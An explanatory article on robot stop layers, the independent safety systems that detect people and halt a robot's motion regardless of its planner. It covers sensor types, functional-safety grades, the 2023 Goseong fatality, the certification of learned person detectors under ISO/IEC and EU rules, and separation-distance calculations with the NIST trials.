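# Robot stop layers: detecting people and halting harmful motion independently of the planner

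## What the stop layer is and where it sits in a robot

A stop layer is a safety system that runs alongside a robot's main control software and can override it. It senses people near the robot, predicts whether the robot's current motion would hurt them, and stops the robot's moving parts if it would. Simple versions have guarded factory machines for decades.

An industrial arm is carrying castings from a conveyor to a press when a worker walks over to clear a jammed part and crosses the arm's path. The computer that plans the arm's motion has misread the camera image, so it keeps sending commands to continue along the path. A second computer, with its own sensor pointed at the floor, detects a body closer than the arm's stopping distance and halts the arm. The first computer is still sending commands when the arm comes to rest, but they have no effect.

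### From planner to motor

A command passes through three stages before anything moves. The planner is whatever generates the robot's intended actions, from a fixed program to a learned model. The motion controller converts the planner's output into a rapid stream of targets for each joint. The motor drive, the power electronics behind each motor, turns those targets into current that moves an effector (an arm, gripper, leg, wheel or tool with which the robot acts on the world). Some planners cover more of these stages than others. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) distinguishes models that send sub-goals to downstream controllers from models that output joint velocities or motor commands directly.

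A stop layer can intervene between any two of these stages. Between the planner and the controller, it can inspect each proposed action and block or replace it, which is called a veto. Learned planners emit actions in batches, more slowly than the controller consumes them, and a person can walk into the robot's path between the first action of a batch and the last. *VLPSA* (2026), a proposal for filtering such planners, therefore checks each action individually. One stage lower, the stop layer can command the motion controller to brake. Below that, it can act on the drives, either cutting motor power or holding the motors at a standstill.

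A stop layer low in the control stack relies on fewer parts, because a drive without power can't act on faulty commands from upstream. But it can do little except stop the robot, whereas a higher layer can also slow the arm or steer it away. And cutting power is a bad way to stop a walking robot, because the robot would fall over.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain of this kind, built at Siemens. A Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, picks up and drops one-inch cubes in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (a row of light beams) covers the cell's open side. When something breaks a beam, a safety controller sends a stop message by radio to a program on the robot's onboard computer, which commands the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. With the radio link working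 normally, the listed delays for sensing, deciding and transmitting total 65 to 120 milliseconds. The robot then takes another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop.

### Four conditions, and some near relatives

A system is a stop layer if it meets four conditions:

1. It detects people by its own means, without relying on the planner's picture of the scene.
2. It predicts harm: it relates the person's position to what the robot is doing and decides whether that motion could injure.
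3. It has the authority to halt the effectors without the planner's consent.
4. It does not depend on the planner, so that no fault or output of the planner can keep it from working.

Even a very crude prediction can satisfy the second condition. A light curtain, which is about the simplest device that still counts as a stop layer, computes nothing about injury. At installation, an engineer works out how far from the machine to place the beams so that the machine stops before anyone who crosses them can reach it. After that, the curtain treats any broken beam as danger. At the other extreme, some research systems recompute the prediction for every command.

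The emergency-stop button fails the first two conditions. It has authority and needs nothing from the planner, but a person has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. Ding and colleagues therefore treat it as a supplement in their cell and base their main safety argument on the light curtain and the layout. The curtain triggers a protective stop, which is a halt that a safety system initiates by itself.

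A fence with an interlocked door is closer to a stop layer, because opening the door stops the robot whatever the planner is doing. But the switch detects only whether the door is open. If a worker steps inside and a colleague shuts the door behind him, the interlock can't detect him, so such cells need strict rules about who may restart the machine and from where.

Some planners also avoid obstacles. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a working inspection cell in which the planner reroutes or slows a robot arm when it detects something in the planned path, while a separate industrial controller manages an emergency-stop circuit as the fallback. The planner's avoidance behaviour detects and predicts, possibly quite well, but it is not independent, because a single perception error corrupts both the plan and the check on it. Ding and colleagues made the same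 distinction in their own robot. Their G1 also has an obstacle stop based on onboard laser ranging, but they left it out of the safety case because nobody had established its failure rate or its independence.

A robot can also be too weak to injure anyone. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, puts such machines in a separate class with reduced requirements for their controls. Stronger "power and force limited" arms stop when they bump into something. Clara Vu, writing in The Robot Report as technology chief of Veo Robotics, objected that these arms stop only after a collision, and that even a small, light arm is hazardous when it carries something sharp. Her company sold a competing approach, but her point about sharp objects is hard to dispute. ISO (2025) reflects it by not using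 the term "collaborative robot", since under the standard only a whole application, with its tool, workpiece and task, can qualify as collaborative.

Of the related approaches, safety training for the language model inside a robot is the furthest from the definition. Such training may teach the model to refuse an order to strike someone, but it does little to protect a worker the model fails to detect while carrying out a harmless order to move a box. It also adds no second system that could intervene. Because the training changes the planner, it fails the third and fourth conditions.

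### What "hardwired" means

Engineers and journalists like to call a stop layer "hardwired", a word that covers a range of constructions.

A stop layer can be as simple as a relay circuit. When a sensor contact opens, electromechanical switches called contactors also open and cut power to the motors. The circuit has no program that could be corrupted. Designers usually put two contactors in series and monitor both, so that the stop still works if one contact welds shut.

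The next device is the safety PLC, an industrial controller that does run a program and has built-in redundancy and self-tests. Robin Schmidt of the robot maker ABB explained in an old round table in the trade magazine ASSEMBLY that two microprocessors of different types, with different operating systems, check each other's results and stop the system safely if they disagree. The pair runs in parallel with the ordinary motion control.

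In designs further along this range, certified safety software shares a chip with other robot functions, so the separation depends on how well the chip and its operating system keep the programs apart. Designs beyond those have no certificate. One example is the program that receives the stop message on Ding and colleagues' humanoid. The onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware, and they claim no safety grade for it. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) proposes running safety perception on low-cost edge computers that monitor each other's health. It presents this as a path toward a recognised safety grade and does not claim to have one.

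"Hardwired" is a useful term for a stop layer if it means that no output from the planner can change the layer's decision. Physical wiring is one way to achieve this, but it limits what the layer can do. A relay can respond to a contact that opens, but it cannot compare a moving arm with a moving person. The stop layer needs more software to predict harm better.

### Safety functions and their grades

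Safety engineers grade protective tasks, which they call safety functions. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), describes a safety function as the whole path from the triggering event, through sensor, logic and power control, to the reaction that puts the machine into a safe state. A safe state is one in which the robot can remain indefinitely without endangering anyone. The designer must specify each function's trigger, reaction, permitted response time, behavior when the energy supply fails, and restart conditions, among other things.

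How reliable the function must be depends on the risk. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) bases the required performance level (PL), from a to e, on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether someone is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether that person could still get out of the way. A parallel family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Both scales measure the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect people. The PL bands below are from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the matching SILs are from DGUV.

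| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standard sets PL d as the default for a robot's protective stop; the emergency stop needs only PL c. The weak end of PL d is just under one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates four million hours annually, so at that rate its operator should expect nearly four such failures a year. A failure injures somebody only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices the fault.

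The failure rates of the links in a safety chain add up. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the logic 5.0 and the two contactors 1.45. The total of about 7.4 is below the limit for PL e, the highest grade. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balancing software takes the place of the contactors. Nobody knows that software's failure rate, so the total can't be calculated and the complete function can't be graded.

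These figures rate the equipment. For design and software errors, which do not occur at a steady rate, the standards prescribe development procedures and tests. Neither the figures nor the procedures show how often a working detector will misclassify a person, for example by labelling a crouching worker as a pallet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people come near a robot ten times an hour and the detector misjudges one encounter in 10,000. It would then miss a person once every thousand hours without any component failing, which is a thousand times the highest failure rate that PL d allows. IEC (2026), the international standards body for electrical equipment, has a draft standard on sensors that protect people, which specifically addresses how well a sensor detects and how dependably it keeps doing so. The 2023 edition of the main control standard has no specific requirements for software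 that uses artificial intelligence, as DGUV point out.

### From fences to learned planners

The idea that a robot should put human safety above its orders is older than industrial robots. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, first published in his 1942 story "Runaround", forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, recounts that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. As engineering, the First Law resembles safety training more than a stop layer, because Asimov placed it inside the robot's own brain. It also requires a robot to act to prevent harm, while a stop layer only halts motion. In one story, a robot snatches a girl out of a tractor's path and knocks the breath out of her, whereas a stop layer would have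 halted the robot and left her in the tractor's path.

Factories at first kept people away from robots with fences, interlocked doors and devices that disabled the machine before anyone could reach it. Better sensors and redundant controllers later made it possible for people and robots to share a space. ISO published a technical specification for this shared work in 2016 and moved most of it into its robot standard in 2025. On 7 September 2026, the European Union recognised the 2025 edition as a way to show conformity with EU machinery law.

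All of this was developed for planners whose behaviour an engineer could know beforehand. A fixed program traces the same path every time, so an engineer can run it, measure its reach and put the fence outside. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements, have no fixed path to measure. Testing every input is impossible, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take so many different values that the count has more than 360,000 digits. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once, but *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) calls it infeasible with current tools for planners that run from image to action through one large network. Training does not guarantee safety either. VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that imitation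 reproduces the demonstrated behaviour without explicitly enforcing safety when the robot is running. Kube and colleagues scored 324 learned robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

The argument for a separate stop layer is that checking whether a motion is harmful is a simpler job than planning it. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* notes that choosing which object to approach may require vision and language, while range or position measurements can be enough to tell whether the next step forward would hit something. A program that reads a few distances is simple enough to prove correct and test exhaustively. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) proposes a more complex filter behind the planner, with safety rules written in ordinary language. Both the part that judges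 each action and the fallback that takes over are learned models, so, as with the planner, nobody can exhaustively check their outputs in advance.

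## Detecting a person

Even a provably correct stop layer is no help to a person who never appears in its measurements. "Detecting a person" can also mean several things, because a sensor system may deliver any of three reports:

- Presence: an object of at least a stated size is inside a stated region.
- Recognition: the object is a person.
- Pose and motion: the person's head, trunk and limbs are at certain positions and moving at certain speeds, each within a stated error.

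A stop layer that receives only presence reports has to stop for a pallet as well as for a worker. If it also receives recognition reports, it can ignore the pallet. With pose and motion reports too, it can let the robot keep moving beside a worker whose hand is moving away, and stop the robot when the hand comes back. But each additional report is another possible source of error. For example, a system can correctly recognise a worker but misplace her hand by 20 centimetres.

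### How the sensors work

A safety laser scanner uses a turning mirror to sweep infrared pulses across a flat plane, and measures distance by timing their return. A pulse takes 20 nanoseconds to reach an object three metres away and come back. An engineer draws a protective field on the floor plan beforehand, and the scanner triggers a stop when it detects anything inside that field. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Tech Briefs that one installation he had shown used scanners at the operators' ankle height.

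A light curtain has a row of transmitters facing a row of receivers, and the gap between neighbouring beams determines how thin an object must be to pass through undetected. The curtain detects people only as they cross it and, like an interlocked door, misses anyone already inside, so the cell needs either a second sensor or a restart button outside, placed where the operator can see the whole floor.

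Depth cameras measure the distance to every point in an image. Some compare the views from two lenses, while others send out light and time its return. They can monitor a whole volume rather than the single plane that a scanner covers.

Radar sends out radio waves and calculates distance and speed from the reflections. Safety radars detect movement against a still background, even the chest movement of someone breathing, and they work through dust and smoke that would block a camera's view. Ultrasonic sensors use sound, which takes about 17 milliseconds to reach an object three metres away and return. Soft clothing absorbs part of the sound, and a slanted surface deflects it away from the sensor.

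A capacitive skin consists of electrodes under the robot's cover. The human body conducts electricity, so it disturbs the electric field around the electrodes before it touches the robot. This leaves the robot little time to react. If an arm moving at one metre per second detects a hand 20 centimetres away, it will reach the hand within 0.2 seconds unless it slows down.

| Sensor | Usual range | Smallest detectable object | Response time | Main blind spots |
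|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | 3–9 m | 30–70 mm | about 0.1 s | Above and below the plane; behind objects |
| Light curtain | up to about 20 m between posts | 14–40 mm | 0.01–0.03 s | Anyone already past the beams |
| Depth camera | a few metres | 55–200 mm | 0.1–0.3 s | A strip above the floor; behind objects |
| Radar | 4–9 m | No fixed size; depends on reflection and movement | about 0.1 s | Behind metal; anything perfectly still |
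| Ultrasound | up to about 6 m | No fixed size; depends on surface and angle | 0.02–0.1 s | Soft or slanted surfaces; the first few centimetres |
| Capacitive skin | up to about 0.3 m | Roughly a hand | about 0.01 s | Tools, loads and any part without electrodes |

The object sizes for depth cameras are the typical values given in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). The other figures are rough values for commercial devices and vary by model.

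A sensor that detects only large objects needs a wider margin around the robot, and so more floor space, because an arm can reach some way into its field before being detected. DGUV calculates this margin for a robot with a depth camera above it, assuming a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a response time of 0.3 seconds. A person covers 480 millimetres in that time. DGUV adds the distance an arm can reach in undetected, 50 millimetres for error in the measured position, and the size of the smallest detectable object. If that size is 200 millimetres, the system needs a margin of 1,580 millimetres around the robot's reach. At 70 millimetres, a whole outstretched arm can still pass undetected, so the margin falls only to 1,450 millimetres. At 55 millimetres, the system can typically detect the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand pass undetected and the margin falls to 973 millimetres.

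### Stopping for everything, or only for people

Suppose a laser scanner and a camera with a trained person detector both watch the floor around a robot that stacks boxes. The scanner stops the robot for a worker, a forklift or a dropped carton, so some of its stops are needless and reduce production. The detector avoids some of these stops by ignoring the carton, but if it mistakes a person for something harmless, the robot keeps moving towards that person.

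Detecting presence is also far easier to test than recognising a person. The specification names a size, so an inspector can hold a rod of that diameter in the detection field and check that the robot stops. For whole-body detection, DGUV gives 200 millimetres as the largest test piece that the sensor standards allow. There is no equivalent test piece for "a person", because people may be kneeling, wearing hooded raincoats or carrying ladders, and nobody can list in advance every form a camera might have to recognise.

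Three cases show how differently the two approaches fail.

**Someone lying down.** Presence sensors can miss a person lying down simply because the person is below the area they monitor. A depth camera's protective field has to stop short of the floor, because small measurement errors would otherwise make the floor register as an intruder. DGUV's research institute had people try to crawl through the gap. Of 43 school pupils aged 14 or over, 41 got under a field whose lower edge was 300 millimetres above the floor. At 250 millimetres, 30 of 41 managed it, and at 200 only one did. The 2025 edition of the standard for positioning protective devices limits the height of the lower edge to 200 millimetres where a device serves only to detect whole-body access, and allows 300 only if a risk assessment shows that this is enough. A scanner plane set too high can also pass over a collapsed worker.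 A camera with a person detector can include the floor in its view, but it may not recognise a body lying across a walkway if its training images mostly showed people on their feet.

A presence sensor protects a worker half hidden behind a pallet only by accident, because it stops the robot for the pallet. If an engineer excludes the pallet's usual place from the detection field, the worker loses that protection, since the pallet blocks the sensor's view of the space behind it. DGUV's remedy for overhead cameras is to extend the field upwards in a cone to the lens, so that any large object blocking the view also triggers a stop. The system then treats space it cannot observe as occupied. A person detector may have only a head and one shoulder in view, and if it fails to detect them, its output is the same as for an empty floor. People can also hide each other. Falco named one operator standing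 close to another as a problem that complicates monitoring several people.

A scanner stops the robot for a worker carrying a box, but it would also stop it for the box alone. This is a problem where boxes are supposed to pass. Many palletising cells therefore suspend the light curtain while a load goes through, which engineers call muting, and another sensor has to distinguish loads from people. Cameras have difficulty recognising a worker behind a large carton because it hides the chest and arms, leaving little of the worker's outline visible.

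An engineer can find most of the presence sensor's gaps on a drawing of the cell and close them with a lower field, a second scanner or a barrier across the crawl space. A drawing doesn't show a trained detector's gaps, because they depend on what its training images contained.

### The death in Goseong

In November 2023 an industrial robot in South Korea killed a man, and newspapers around the world reported that it had mistaken him for a box. According to police, cited in the Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, the accident happened at about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November at a pepper sorting centre in Goseong. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man, a robotics company worker in his forties, was checking its sensor when the arm pushed him against a conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. The Korea Times (2023) carried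 a report from the Yonhap news agency, which cited police, that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box.

A day later, an unnamed police official rejected that account, saying it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", according to the Associated Press report printed as The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death at a vegetable packing* (2023). He said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video indicated that the man had approached with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death as he checks whether it was* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police described the robot as a simple machine that put boxes on pallets and used no advanced artificial intelligence.

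At that point, investigators thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, but they were still looking into technical defects and poor design. The sensor may have had a problem before the accident. According to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box*, sensor trouble had delayed a test planned for 6 November by two days, which would put the accident on the evening before the new date.

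If the unnamed official is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the robot went to pick it up. But that sensor served the planner and was not meant to detect people. None of these news reports mentions a fence, a scanner or a light curtain, so it is unclear whether the cell had no stop layer, whether somebody had suspended it for the inspection, or whether it failed. A working presence sensor around the arm should have stopped it for the man whether or not he was holding anything. The accident is therefore poor evidence that person detectors confuse people with boxes. It better illustrates the danger to people who service robots, because they work in the space that protective devices normally keep clear. The Star also reports that in March of the same year, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan seriously injured a worker who was examining it.

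### Learned detectors under the coming rules

A humanoid that shares aisles with people, carts and pallets would hardly move if it stopped for every object nearby. Manufacturers therefore want detectors that recognise people, which in practice means using machine learning. Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that the fifth generation of its warehouse humanoid, Digit, will detect people with onboard software running on Nvidia safety hardware.

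The standard that should cover such detectors is unfinished, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a detector to any part of it. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of artificial-intelligence and functional-safety experts is writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as a project. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and its ISO/IEC entry shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

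The best guide to what the standard will ask is the technical report it builds on, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It asks first what the AI does:

- At usage level A1, AI can make decisions within a safety-related system.
- At A2, it works inside such a system without making those decisions, for example in diagnostics.
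- B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development.
- At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At D, enough separation exists that the AI cannot affect the safety function at all.

It then classifies the technology by how far known engineering methods can show it to be safe. For class I, existing safety standards are enough. For class II, they are enough when combined with additional design and testing methods. For class III, no suitable methods were known when the report appeared.

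A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop belongs at level A1, and the report considers deep-learning models likely to fall into class II or III. To use one, a manufacturer has to argue that it belongs in class II, which means finding tests and safeguards that make up for the lack of a specification of a person. A learned planner behind a separate, conventional stop layer is harder to classify. It looks like level D, where the existing standards suffice, but a planner that steers close to people could also fit level C, because it changes how often the safety system has to act, which is the report's example of that level.

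Neither question concerns how badly someone could get hurt. KAN, the German commission on workplace safety and standards, published *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* while the report was still a draft. The paper criticised the classes for leaving out the actual risk of the whole system. A detector on a small arm that sorts envelopes could fall in the same cell of the table as one on a 129-kilogram humanoid. Agility Robotics, which contributes to TS 22440, wants it to require measured performance for AI in safety functions, including detection of the AI's own failures. The company also wants it to require monitoring after deployment to find unanticipated conditions.

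The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* confirms. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, one of which is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

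Most person detectors learn before sale and then stay fixed, so on a narrow reading of "self-evolving" they fall outside the category. Cristal Standards (2025) argues for a broader, unofficial reading that includes them, because they evolved during training and the results show up in operation. TR 5469 gives the narrow reading some support, since it warns specifically that continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. But a trained network's response to an unfamiliar image is equally hard to predict whether or not the network keeps learning, and that is the better reason for an outside check. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks having to redo the assessment.

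An amendment of July 2026 takes machinery out of the direct application of the EU's AI Act and instructs the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, these must apply by 2 August 2028, up to 18 months after the regulation itself. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among the subjects they must cover. Until standards specific to AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity. EUROGIP expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a company making both the machine and its AI safety component will in principle avoid two separate assessments.

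### How many hours without a failure

Whatever the final wording of these rules, a manufacturer will have to show that the detector rarely misses people. The obvious way to do this is to run the detector for a long time and count the misses.

Suppose misses occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, that rate is about 3/n. After n hours without a miss, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n per hour.

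The PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours is a reasonable yardstick for missed detections, even though it formally covers only equipment faults. Showing a rate below it takes about 3 million hours without a miss, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. One miss during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The stricter end of PL d, one failure in 10 million hours, requires 30 million hours without a miss.

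If 1,000 robots each ran 4,000 hours a year, they would collect 3 million hours in nine months. However, they would be operating near people before anyone had shown that the detector could protect them.

Digit shows how far the field is from such numbers. Its earlier generations have worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*. Agility Robotics states that every humanoid it has deployed so far has worked behind physical barriers, so those hours didn't test whether the robots can detect people. Even if the detector had watched for people during all of those hours and missed none, the upper bound would be 3/65,000, or about 4.6 in 100,000 per hour, which is 46 times the PL d limit. The first customers get early access to the new model, with its onboard detection, in the first half of 2027, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics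 lifts the cage*.

Even 3 million hours among people would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. The calculation assumes that every miss is noticed, but nobody records a miss when the robot passes an undetected worker at a safe distance. It also assumes that the software stays the same, so a new version of the detector needs a new count or an argument for why the old hours still apply. The least reliable assumption is that failures occur randomly at a constant rate. A detector that cannot recognise people in reflective orange overalls may miss them every time. It would have no such failures in a warehouse where everyone wears blue, so its record there would not be evidence that it can detect workers at a site where the overalls are orange.

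### Getting by with fewer hours

The main ways to address this problem are to stage the dangerous situations, to monitor the detector while it runs, and to add a second sensor that works on a different principle.

Staged tests are most useful for situations that are rare in practice. Suppose someone lies on the floor within reach of a robot once in 10,000 hours. If the detector misses at most one such person in 100, this situation adds no more than one miss in a million hours. The same rule of 3/n applies to trials, so 300 trials without a miss would be enough to show this, and a test team could run them in a few days. Common situations need far more trials. If workers approach the robot ten times an hour, the detector may miss no more than one approach in 10 million, which takes 30 million trials without a miss to show. At one trial every ten seconds, that would take nine and a half years.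 The limit of one miss in a million hours also applies to all the situations combined.

These figures are only as reliable as the list of situations tested. A team that tests crouching, lying and half-hidden people may still leave out a worker behind a sheet of clear plastic. The trials also have to vary, since 300 trials with one dummy in one spot come close to repeating a single trial. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 lists limited test coverage among the basic problems of verifying AI, along with the lack of a specification to test against. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example safety argument for a learned object detector in a car. The example is a useful model for robots, but a detector trained for roads would have to detect people who look different in a warehouse, many of them much closer and partly behind shelving.

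Monitoring means checking, while the robot runs, whether the detector can be trusted. The monitor can look for a dirty lens, poor light, frozen images or scenes unlike those in the training data, and stop the robot when it finds them. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes a matching pattern from the draft of TR 5469, in which the learned component has a simple backup without AI. The backup may perform worse, and it can be just a fail-safe null action. For an industrial arm, that could be a stop. The pattern works well when there are signs of failure that the monitor can detect. It is weaker when the detector is confidently wrong about a clear, well-lit image, because the monitor then has nothing unusual to find. Making the monitor more sensitive to signs of uncertainty catches more of these errors but causes more false stops.

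A second sensor helps most when its misses have different causes. If a camera misses one person in 1,000 and a radar independently misses one in 1,000, both miss the same person only one time in a million. But real sensors share some causes of failure, such as a steel rack that hides a worker from both. If the radar also misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, the pair misses one person in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent sensors. imec, a research institute in Belgium, recommends combining several kinds of sensor so that detection still works in fog or when something blocks the view. It also expects fixed algorithms working across several wavelengths to be more reliable than algorithms based only on large labelled datasets. imec has an interest in the outcome, because the researcher it profiles leads a spin-off that is developing such a system. It gives no miss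 rates for the combination.

The rule for combining the two sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. If a laser scanner stops the robot for any object and a learned detector can only add further stops, a miss by the detector leaves the scanner's protection intact. This arrangement fits usage level C in TR 5469, which covers AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. But the detector then cannot prevent false stops, which was the main reason to install it. To prevent them, it would have to be able to cancel the scanner's stop whenever it classified the object as a pallet. The detector is then used for safety decisions, at level A1, and one misclassification sends the robot towards a person the scanner had already detected.

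A designer can instead divide the floor into two zones. In the inner zone, the scanner stops the robot for any object. Farther out, the robot slows down if the detector identifies an approaching object as a person. If the detector misses someone, the scanner can still stop the robot in time, provided that the inner zone is large enough for the robot to stop from full speed.

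## Predicting contact from distance and speed

The required size of a protective zone depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stops. DGUV's margin for an overhead depth camera counts only the person's movement, because the margin surrounds everything the arm can reach. Many cells have no room for such a margin, and in some jobs a worker has to step within the arm's reach to load parts. Speed and separation monitoring measures the gap from the robot's current position, so a person can stand within its reach while the arm works on the far side. The stop layer continually compares this gap with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time, and stops the robot if the gap is smaller.

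A stop layer that predicts contact from distance and speed treats every contact with a moving robot as harmful. It checks only whether stopping now would still prevent contact and, like a light curtain, does not estimate injury.

### Six distances added together

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on shared workspaces, builds the distance from six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as:

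Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can come towards the robot between the measurement and the moment the robot is at rest. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the braking time.
- Sr is how far the robot travels towards the person during the reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot travels while braking. At constant deceleration, this is half its starting speed multiplied by the braking time.
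- C is the reach allowance, the distance an arm can get into the monitored space before the sensor registers it.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's position.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's position error as typically 0.1 millimetres, which is small enough to ignore. The person's position error is much larger, because the scanner's resolution is coarse and its scans may be misaligned.

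Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving towards her at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.3 seconds to brake. The reach allowance is 0.2 metres, and the two position errors add up to 0.1 metres. The worker covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops, while the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding the reach allowance and position errors gives a protective separation distance of 1.19 metres. The table repeats the calculation for the same arm at half and at twice the speed.

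| | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 0.15 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Person's travel (Sh) | 0.40 m | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking (Sr) | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot's travel while braking (Ss) | 0.04 m | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Reach allowance (C) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position errors (Zd + Zr) | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
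| Protective separation distance | 0.79 m | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

Doubling the speed from 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second quadruples the braking distance, because the arm starts twice as fast and brakes for twice as long. The longer braking time also lets the worker walk another 0.48 metres. If the arm can reach one metre in every direction, the floor area in which a person might trigger a stop grows from 15 to 33 square metres. A faster robot can therefore do less work in a busy hall, because people stop it more often.

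One remedy is to run the robot fast while nobody is near and slow it down as someone approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with an inner protective field, where the robot stops, and an outer warning field. Between the two boundaries, the robot's permitted speed rises in a straight line from zero to its normal speed. For the arm in the table, the formula gives a distance of 0.46 metres as the speed approaches zero and 2.22 metres at full speed. A straight line between those points is safe but slightly too cautious. At 1.19 metres, it permits 0.83 metres per second, although the arm could safely run at 1.0. The paper also proposes tracking where operators stand, then redrawing the fields and comparing the old and new layouts on cost, cycle time and space.

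### The NIST trials

NIST, the US standards institute, helped draft the monitoring part of ISO/TS 15066 and tested an early version of the formula in 2011. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an arm hanging from an overhead rail, with two laser scanners about five metres apart sweeping the space below it at a height of 0.4 metres. Software grouped the scanner readings into legs and the legs into people, and tracked each person's position and speed. A controller paused the arm whenever someone came closer than the calculated distance. The team ran the arm back and forth over about two metres and pushed a mannequin on a wheeled platform towards it. Six infrared cameras recorded the positions of both, with an error of at most 5.3 centimetres.

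In the first trial, the controller assumed that the mannequin was always approaching at 2.0 metres per second. The arm moved at 0.5 metres per second and braked at 5 metres per second squared, and the reaction time was 0.41 seconds. These values gave a stopping threshold of 2.15 metres, measured from the centre of the gripper to the centre of the mannequin. The team counted any distance below 1.15 metres as contact, to allow for the size of both bodies and for errors in position. In all four approaches, the arm stopped before the distance fell to 1.15 metres.

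The controller then switched to the mannequin's measured speed. The arm stopped in time when it was moving at 0.5 or 1.0 metres per second, but at 2.0 metres per second it was still moving when the mannequin reached the contact distance. Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's position could explain this. Another possible explanation is an omission in their arithmetic. The contact distance of 1.15 metres consists of 0.9 metres for the person and 0.25 for the robot, but they included only the 0.9 when calculating the first trial's threshold of 2.15 metres. Including both would have given 2.40 metres. If the controller made the same omission, it issued every stop 0.25 metres too late. However, their description of the controller includes both allowances, so the error may be only in the printed sum.

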